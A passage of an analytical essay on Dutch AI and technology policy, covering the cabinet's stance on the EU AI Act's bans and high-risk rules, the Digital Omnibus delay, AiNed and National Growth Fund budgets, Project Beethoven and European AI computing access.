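D66 thought real-time facial recognition already went too far. The cabinet could reply that a total ban would also stop the police from using it in an urgent search for a kidnapped child. But even a narrow exception requires cameras and software that are ready for use. Once a country has bought them, a later government would only have to change the law to use them more widely, and the Dutch amendments would not have solved that problem.

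### Predicting crime

The Parliament also wanted to ban systems that use profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit an offence. D66 fully agreed and asked the cabinet to argue for this in Brussels. The cabinet refused. It recognised the risks to human rights, but thought that risk assessments were very valuable to public bodies, which could use them fairly with enough safeguards. It wanted to put all such systems on the high-risk list instead, which would have made the list considerably longer than in the Council text.

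Adriaansens wrote in her letter that the bans proposed by the Parliament would cause problems for law enforcement, migration, taxes and social security. The ban on prediction covered administrative offences as well as crimes, so it might have applied to systems that look for benefit fraud.

After the childcare benefits scandal, this was an awkward argument for a Dutch cabinet to make. High-risk status would have required the tax authority to document its risk models and check their data, and perhaps someone would have noticed the problem sooner. But the developer does much of that checking, and a public body that has built a fraud model is not the best judge of whether it is fair. D66's ban would have avoided this difficulty, but it would also have ruled out some useful systems. The cabinet gave no examples of those, so it is hard to say how much would have been lost.

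The cabinet was cautious about two other proposals from the Parliament to protect citizens. One would let people go to court over how a supervisor handled their complaint, which the cabinet feared would overburden supervisors. The other would require every user of a high-risk system to assess its effects on human rights. The cabinet proposed that users assess only the risks the developer could not have found, because a hospital or municipality cannot judge how a company trained its model.

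### The final Act compared with the Dutch aims

The negotiators reached a political agreement a week after the cabinet's December answers. The final Act is close to what the cabinet wanted on general-purpose AI, but further from it on crime prediction.

| Dutch aim in autumn 2023 | Final Act |
| --- | --- |
| Transparency for all foundation models | Yes, with lighter duties for many open-source models |
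| Risk analysis and mitigation for larger models | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| European supervision | Yes, by the Commission |
| Codes of practice only on top of legal duties | Yes; developers can follow a code to show that they comply |
| Duties for anyone who puts a general-purpose system to high-risk use | Yes |
| Three narrower exceptions for real-time biometric identification | Yes, on all three points |
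| High-risk status instead of a ban for crime prediction | Partly |
| High-risk status for the recommendation algorithms of very large platforms | No |

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public safety and fundamental rights, as the cabinet had wanted. Under the article on biometric identification, a threat to life or physical safety must be imminent, and a threat to health no longer justifies using the technology. A fixed list of serious offences replaces the open-ended clause about national sentences.

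The Act bans using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone. It classes other systems that assess this risk for the police as high-risk. D66 therefore got part of the ban it wanted, but the police can still use a system that also draws on facts about someone's criminal activity to support a human decision. The ban doesn't cover administrative offences.

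The hospital in the example would now become a provider even if it left the chatbot unchanged, which closes the gap in the Parliament's text. But a supplier that clearly rules out high-risk use still does not have to help the hospital, so the weakness of the Council text partly remains.

The Netherlands did not necessarily bring about the outcomes in the table that it wanted. The Parliament had asked for a complete ban on real-time biometric identification, so almost any compromise would have narrowed the Council's exceptions. It also wanted binding rules for foundation models. Adriaansens had warned in her October letter that the Netherlands had little direct influence on the trilogue, where the balance among the member states could shift and negotiators traded concessions across subjects.

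### The rules after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The duties for most systems on the high-risk list were due to start that same day, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

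The delay is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. The Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), and the Council gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The law also simplifies the duties of smaller organisations and adds restrictions on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate deepfakes of people without their consent (ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*).

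Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers most of this cosmetic. She thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has given itself more time without changing that.

The Dutch government did not want to lower those demands when the Omnibus was under discussion. In December 2025 Frederik Jansen of the right-wing Forum voor Democratie proposed a motion asking it to argue for a higher threshold for classifying a system as high-risk, because the duties weigh most heavily on small companies. Vincent Karremans, then minister of Economic Affairs and a VVD member like Adriaansens, advised against the motion. He called the requirements proportionate and said that the EU had only just agreed on them, but did not rule out changes after a proper analysis (Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad d.d. 5 december 2025*). In the same debate, D66 worried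 that the wider Omnibus plans would weaken privacy and protection against discrimination.

France, Germany and Italy wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave models to codes of conduct. But because of the postponement, the rules for models are now in force while most of those for high-risk uses are not. Until December 2027, a hospital can use a chatbot to rank its emergency patients without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though it must still comply with privacy and medical device laws.

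## Public money for AI and chips, and whether it was enough

In the January 2023 committee debate, Van Weerdenburg of the PVV accused the cabinet of passing off plans as action on AI. Adriaansens rejected this outright and listed the cabinet's investments. The largest was €230 million for knowledge, innovation and talent in AI, which she called "really a lot of money". She didn't say what the amount covered, but most of it was almost certainly for AiNed, a programme that began before she became a minister.

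### AiNed and the National Growth Fund

AiNed gets its money from the National Growth Fund, which the government set up in 2020 to strengthen the economy in the long term. The fund started with €20 billion for 2021 to 2025, according to a Tweede Kamer budget paper. Ministries submitted proposals, and a committee chaired by Jeroen Dijsselbloem, a former finance minister, advised the cabinet on them.

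The committee could recommend a firm grant, a conditional grant or a reservation, which sets money aside for a plan that still needs work. In the first round it recommended €4,117 million for ten proposals, but less than a sixth of that was in firm grants, according to the *Kamerbrief bekostiging investeringsvoorstellen uit Nationaal Groeifonds*. Most of the announced money was therefore conditional or reserved.

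AiNed was one of the ten. Vennekens reported in *AiNed investment programme* (2021) that Mona Keijzer, then state secretary for Economic Affairs, submitted it on behalf of companies, research institutes and public bodies, including the Netherlands AI Coalition. AiNed proposed twelve instruments to remove obstacles to the use of AI, according to the Tweede Kamer record of the committee's advice. The cabinet announced it as a €276 million programme in the Government of the Netherlands' *Innovative projects given additional €1.35 billion boost* (2021), but only €44 million of that was a firm grant, and the total then shrank twice.

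| Part of the AiNed budget (€ million) | April 2021 | April 2022 | After the review of the conditional part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm grant | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Conditional grant | 44 | 44 | 28.5 |
| From the reservation | 188 | 116.5 | 116.5 |
| Total | 276 | 204.5 | 189 |

The figures for 2022 come from a tender document on TenderNed, the government's procurement website. Adriaansens had been in office for three months by then. Her ministry had applied jointly with the AI Coalition, as the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds (2022) noted in its advice that month. She can therefore take some credit for the second instalment, but not for the idea.

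The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds made the last cut when it reviewed the conditional €44 million. It approved money for fellowships, European programmes and the ELSA labs, which study the ethical, legal and societal aspects of AI. It cut €0.5 million from the running costs and refused €15 million for "system breakthrough projects", because it was not convinced of the quality of the plan for these projects or of what they would add to the economy. The remaining parts add up to €189 million, the programme's size according to *Beantwoording Kamervragen over de begroting 2026 van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2026).

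AiNed spent €50 million of its budget on four InnovationLabs and five Learning Communities, according to Computable. In the labs, companies work with research institutes to bring AI products to market faster. In the learning communities, they work with colleges and universities to train their staff. The projects are in health care, transport and logistics, manufacturing, and energy. AiNed was meant to help ordinary companies and hospitals use AI, not to build a Dutch competitor to ChatGPT. For that purpose, €189 million is a reasonable sum, though not a large one.

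### The €230 million and the other amounts

AiNed's total at the time of the debate was €25.5 million less than the amount Adriaansens mentioned. She gave no breakdown, but the most likely explanation is that she included funding for ROBUST, a research programme on trustworthy and explainable AI. She told the committee that the research council NWO was contributing €25 million to ROBUST, which together with AiNed comes to €229.5 million. She then said that her own ministry was adding €7.5 million "on top of that".

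ROBUST started in early 2023 and runs for ten years. It funds PhD positions and labs where universities and companies do research together.

Adriaansens also mentioned €80 million for NOLAI, the national education lab for AI. This money also came from the Growth Fund, but it cannot be part of the €230 million. In NOLAI, schools work with Radboud University and others on AI for primary and secondary education. The fund's committee had reserved another €63 million to scale up the lab's prototypes. Adriaansens wanted the lab to produce things that work in the classroom, and noted that digital literacy was not yet in the curriculum.

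When D66 asked about self-reliance, Adriaansens pointed in part to European money. She said the European Commission spent about €1 billion a year on AI, and that total investment in the EU was an estimated €20 billion a year. She called that a lot by European standards, but did not say whether it was enough compared with America and China, which she said was "always the question".

### The generative AI strategy of January 2024

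A year later the cabinet published a strategy for generative AI, which produces text and images. The government had set aside €204.5 million to encourage AI investment, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch to use Europe's AI Act 'immediately,' invest $222 million in sector*. That is exactly AiNed's total from April 2022, so it was almost certainly the same money announced again.

The strategy also promised to follow the essence of the AI Act at once. The cabinet wrote that the law was "immediately effective as law in the Netherlands", which was wrong because the EU had not yet formally adopted it. A spokesperson for the interior ministry told Sterling, more sensibly, that the government would start with what it already knew instead of waiting for final answers. Ministries could do that with their own systems, but companies could ignore the promise without penalty because no supervisor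 could yet enforce the law.

The cabinet expected Dutch companies to struggle to compete with the large American and Chinese ones, which were ahead in software and had bought far more computing power. It hoped European cooperation would give Dutch companies a foothold.

### The dispute over a coordination centre

The January 2023 debate was officially about the WRR's report on AI. The government had asked for this advice in 2018, and the council delivered a 500-page report with ten recommendations in late 2021. One was to set up a coordination centre for AI. The cabinet replied about a year later, in eighteen pages, and rejected the centre.

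Van Weerdenburg called the reply "window dressing". She read out phrases from it, such as "it is on the agenda" and "the action plan is now being worked out", and said that writing down a plan is not the same as carrying it out. She asked why the government had sought advice if it had already decided it needed nothing more. Adriaansens replied that the cabinet had developed its own plans while the WRR was still writing, and admitted that the two might not have been connected well enough.

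Van Weerdenburg gave a good example, the €200 million a year for digital skills that the cabinet had presented as its answer to the WRR's call to demystify AI. She said this money was for teaching people to use a computer and had just been labelled as AI spending. Adriaansens replied that people can only use AI if they know how a computer works, and left the rest to Van Huffelen, who agreed that basic skills were not enough to demystify AI. Van Weerdenburg was wrong, however, to suspect that a promised survey of digital skills was one that Statistics Netherlands had run for years. Van Huffelen explained that the University of Amsterdam was developing a separate, more detailed one.

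Adriaansens said that the centre was a means to coordination and that the cabinet should not confuse the means with the end. For coordination, she pointed to the AI Coalition and a committee of senior officials from the ministries, as well as the AP's new directorate. She also objected in principle to putting coordination outside the government, because that moves the responsibility elsewhere, whereas "we have taken the responsibility ourselves".

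Van Weerdenburg replied that parliament could not see what happened in these "little consultation clubs" and had to rely on ministers' letters, which she no longer trusted. She wanted an independent centre with open results, where anyone could bring a question. Adriaansens asked for a chance to report on progress first, and promised to do so in plain language. Rajkowski of the VVD sided with Adriaansens and thought the coordination was already happening in another form.

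Adriaansens was right about coordination between ministries. If two ministers buy incompatible systems, an independent centre can complain but can't overrule them, and parliament can't hold a centre to account as it can a minister. But her argument doesn't apply to the other half of the proposal. A school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor needs good advice, and giving it takes no responsibility away from any minister. D66 also wanted a place to combine legal, technical, economic and ethical knowledge. Adriaansens answered that the AI Coalition's regional hubs, of which she thought there were five or perhaps more, already did this.

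The idea came back after she left, when the cabinet mentioned in its position on a European AI strategy from October 2025 that it might explore an AI competence centre for the whole government (the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Mededeling Apply AI-strategie*). This centre would serve public bodies, so it is closer to what D66 wanted than to Van Weerdenburg's independent centre.

### Chips and Project Beethoven

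Adriaansens set out her industrial policy most clearly in a March 2024 Reuters interview, published by the Cyprus Mail. She wanted Europe to support key technologies quickly and selectively, choosing those in which it was already strong. For the Netherlands that meant above all semiconductors, because of ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. She planned to tell Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for industry, that Europe needed a strategy for such technologies.

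Adriaansens complained that Europe was moving too slowly. The European Chips Act was meant to counter American and Chinese subsidies, but the EU had so far approved support under it for only one factory, in the French town of Crolles. Europe had good ideas, she said, but "we need to act, and we're not so good at that".

She was more cautious about protecting technology. Her ministry had introduced security checks on foreign investments in tech companies, and the Netherlands had joined the American-led effort to keep ASML's best machines out of China. But the Netherlands is a small trading country that needs other countries to keep their economies open, and she did not promise to support further restrictions, which she said also had negative side effects.

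Officials are bad at predicting which start-ups will succeed, and funding existing strengths lets them choose companies that already have, such as ASML. But this approach also directs public money to the companies that need it least, and it offers little to a new field in which the country is not yet strong. The government might have funded very little AI if it had applied the approach strictly.

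The best example of the approach is Project Beethoven, which the cabinet presented later that month. ASML had complained about plans to limit the number of foreign workers and students, and about a shortage of housing and electricity around its headquarters in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven. Some feared it would expand abroad. The national government and the region agreed to spend about €2.5 billion on the area's housing, roads, public transport, electricity grid and technical education. As minister of Economic Affairs, Adriaansens was the cabinet's main contact for the company and defended the package, but other ministers were responsible for its housing, transport and education measures.

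Chipmaking equipment matters to AI because large models need enormous numbers of advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC needs ASML's machines to manufacture them. The Netherlands therefore has a strong position in the AI industry without having a leading AI developer. In the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's 2025 *Mededeling AI Continent Actieplan*, the cabinet also called advanced semiconductors essential for AI.

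Still, counting Beethoven as AI spending would be misleading. A new railway station in Eindhoven helps ASML recruit engineers, but it does not give Dutch AI start-ups any computing time. The chips made with ASML's machines mostly go to data centres in other countries, and Dutch companies then rent them from American cloud providers.

Beethoven is also hard to judge. ASML still has its headquarters in Veldhoven, but nobody knows whether it would have left without the package, and students who start a technical degree because of the extra money need years to finish it. Politicians liked it. When VVD members asked in January 2026 whether it could be a blueprint for the tech sector in Amsterdam, Karremans said yes and that he wanted to use its lessons for other markets and regions, but he gave no figures on what it had achieved.

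### European supercomputers for AI start-ups

Computing power was the more direct problem for AI companies. In early 2024 the Commission proposed letting start-ups train AI models on the supercomputers of EuroHPC, a European partnership that buys and runs them. According to the Tweede Kamer record, Adriaansens answered parliament's questions about the proposal on 8 May 2024, also on behalf of the education minister.

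Members of GroenLinks-PvdA asked why a start-up would use a European machine if an American one was easier. The answer was that companies remained free to go elsewhere, but a start-up whose application succeeded would get computing time for free, or for much less than a commercial supplier charged. Applicants submit a proposal through the Commission's website, independent experts rank the proposals on quality, and the EuroHPC board approves the list.

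That is a slow way to get computing time, since a company can rent chips from an American provider the same day. The members asked whether the plan would remove bureaucratic obstacles as well as financial ones, and Adriaansens answered that reducing bureaucracy was not part of it. She added that a government agency, the RVO, helped small companies with their applications. It is a little odd that a minister who wanted Europe to speed up had to defend a scheme in which start-ups wait for a panel of experts, but the free computing time is still useful to those that can wait.

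The members also asked whether the Netherlands could build an AI sector without its own AI supercomputer. Adriaansens thought it could, because Dutch users could apply for time on the shared European machines or the government could buy a share in one abroad. She expected a Dutch machine to help attract data and talent, and the cabinet was looking into a national facility.

Her successors continued with this plan. By January 2026, Karremans considered the "AI factory" in Groningen, which combines a supercomputer with data and expert help, one of the foundations of Dutch AI policy.

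### What became of the money

The coalition that took over in July 2024 cancelled the Growth Fund's remaining funding rounds. Existing projects could continue, and the fund now invests €11 billion in 50 programmes, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2026). Many conditional promises have since become firm. Ministries had about €4.5 billion in firm grants when the government drew up the 2024 budget, and €7.4 billion by April 2026, according to a budget paper published by the Eerste Kamer (2026).

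The projects have been so difficult to run that the government ordered a study of the problems from ABDTOPConsult, a group of senior civil servants who advise other parts of government. *Groeien in uitvoering* recommended using ordinary subsidies and existing rules where possible. This suggests that the fund's special arrangements had made the projects harder to run than necessary, though the recommendation was not about AiNed in particular.

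It is not yet known whether AiNed has helped the economy. The fund's first evaluation was due in 2026, but Adriaansens's successor, Dirk Beljaarts, warned that it would be an interim one, covering progress and early results. Later evaluations will not start until 2031, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken. So far, there is evidence that AiNed set up labs and training programmes, but not that these have led Dutch companies to use AI more or better.

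Later ministers were less satisfied with the scale of investment than Adriaansens had been. In August 2025 Karremans and Eddie van Marum, the state secretary for digitalisation, told parliament that the EU was falling further behind in the most powerful AI (the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Reactie op factsheets digitale strategische autonomie* (2025)). They cited these figures:

| | United States | China | Europe |
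| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private AI investment in 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion | $19 billion, including the UK |
| Share of AI patents | 14% | 70% | 3% |
| Share of the world's computing power for AI | 74% | 14% | 4–5% (EU only) |

China's low figure for private investment excludes the state, which put an estimated $210 billion of venture capital into companies between 2013 and 2023.

Adjusted for population, the American investment would be almost $6 billion a year for a country the size of the Netherlands. AiNed has €189 million for its whole duration. Comparing private money with public money is a bit unfair, but the gap is too large for any programme like AiNed to have closed. To match the Americans, the Dutch government would have needed private investors to provide most of the money.

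Karremans and Van Marum said those investors held back because companies find it hard to grow across European borders, capital markets are less developed, energy is expensive, and talented people leave for the United States. They added that the EU had focused on regulating digital technology and paid too little attention to innovation. More subsidies would not solve most of these problems. The ministers also saw strengths, including good universities and relatively many AI start-ups per inhabitant.

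Their remedy was close to what Adriaansens had told Reuters. Europe could not lead in everything, so it should choose technologies in which it was already strong. The cabinet repeated this in its response to the Commission's plan to spend about €1 billion by 2027 on getting industry to use AI. The cabinet doubted that such a "relatively limited budget" would make a real difference, and wanted a sharper focus, for example on niches. But by then it had resigned and could not decide on extra Dutch money.

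The European Commission wanted to build AI gigafactories, far larger than the facility in Groningen. In 2025 the Ministerie van Economische Zaken considered heavy public spending on them risky because the market was changing so fast. It preferred private money, with governments perhaps covering part of the risk. In a January 2026 answer, Karremans wrote that the Netherlands needed to do more to strengthen its AI sector, but that the government had not reserved any money for a gigafactory.
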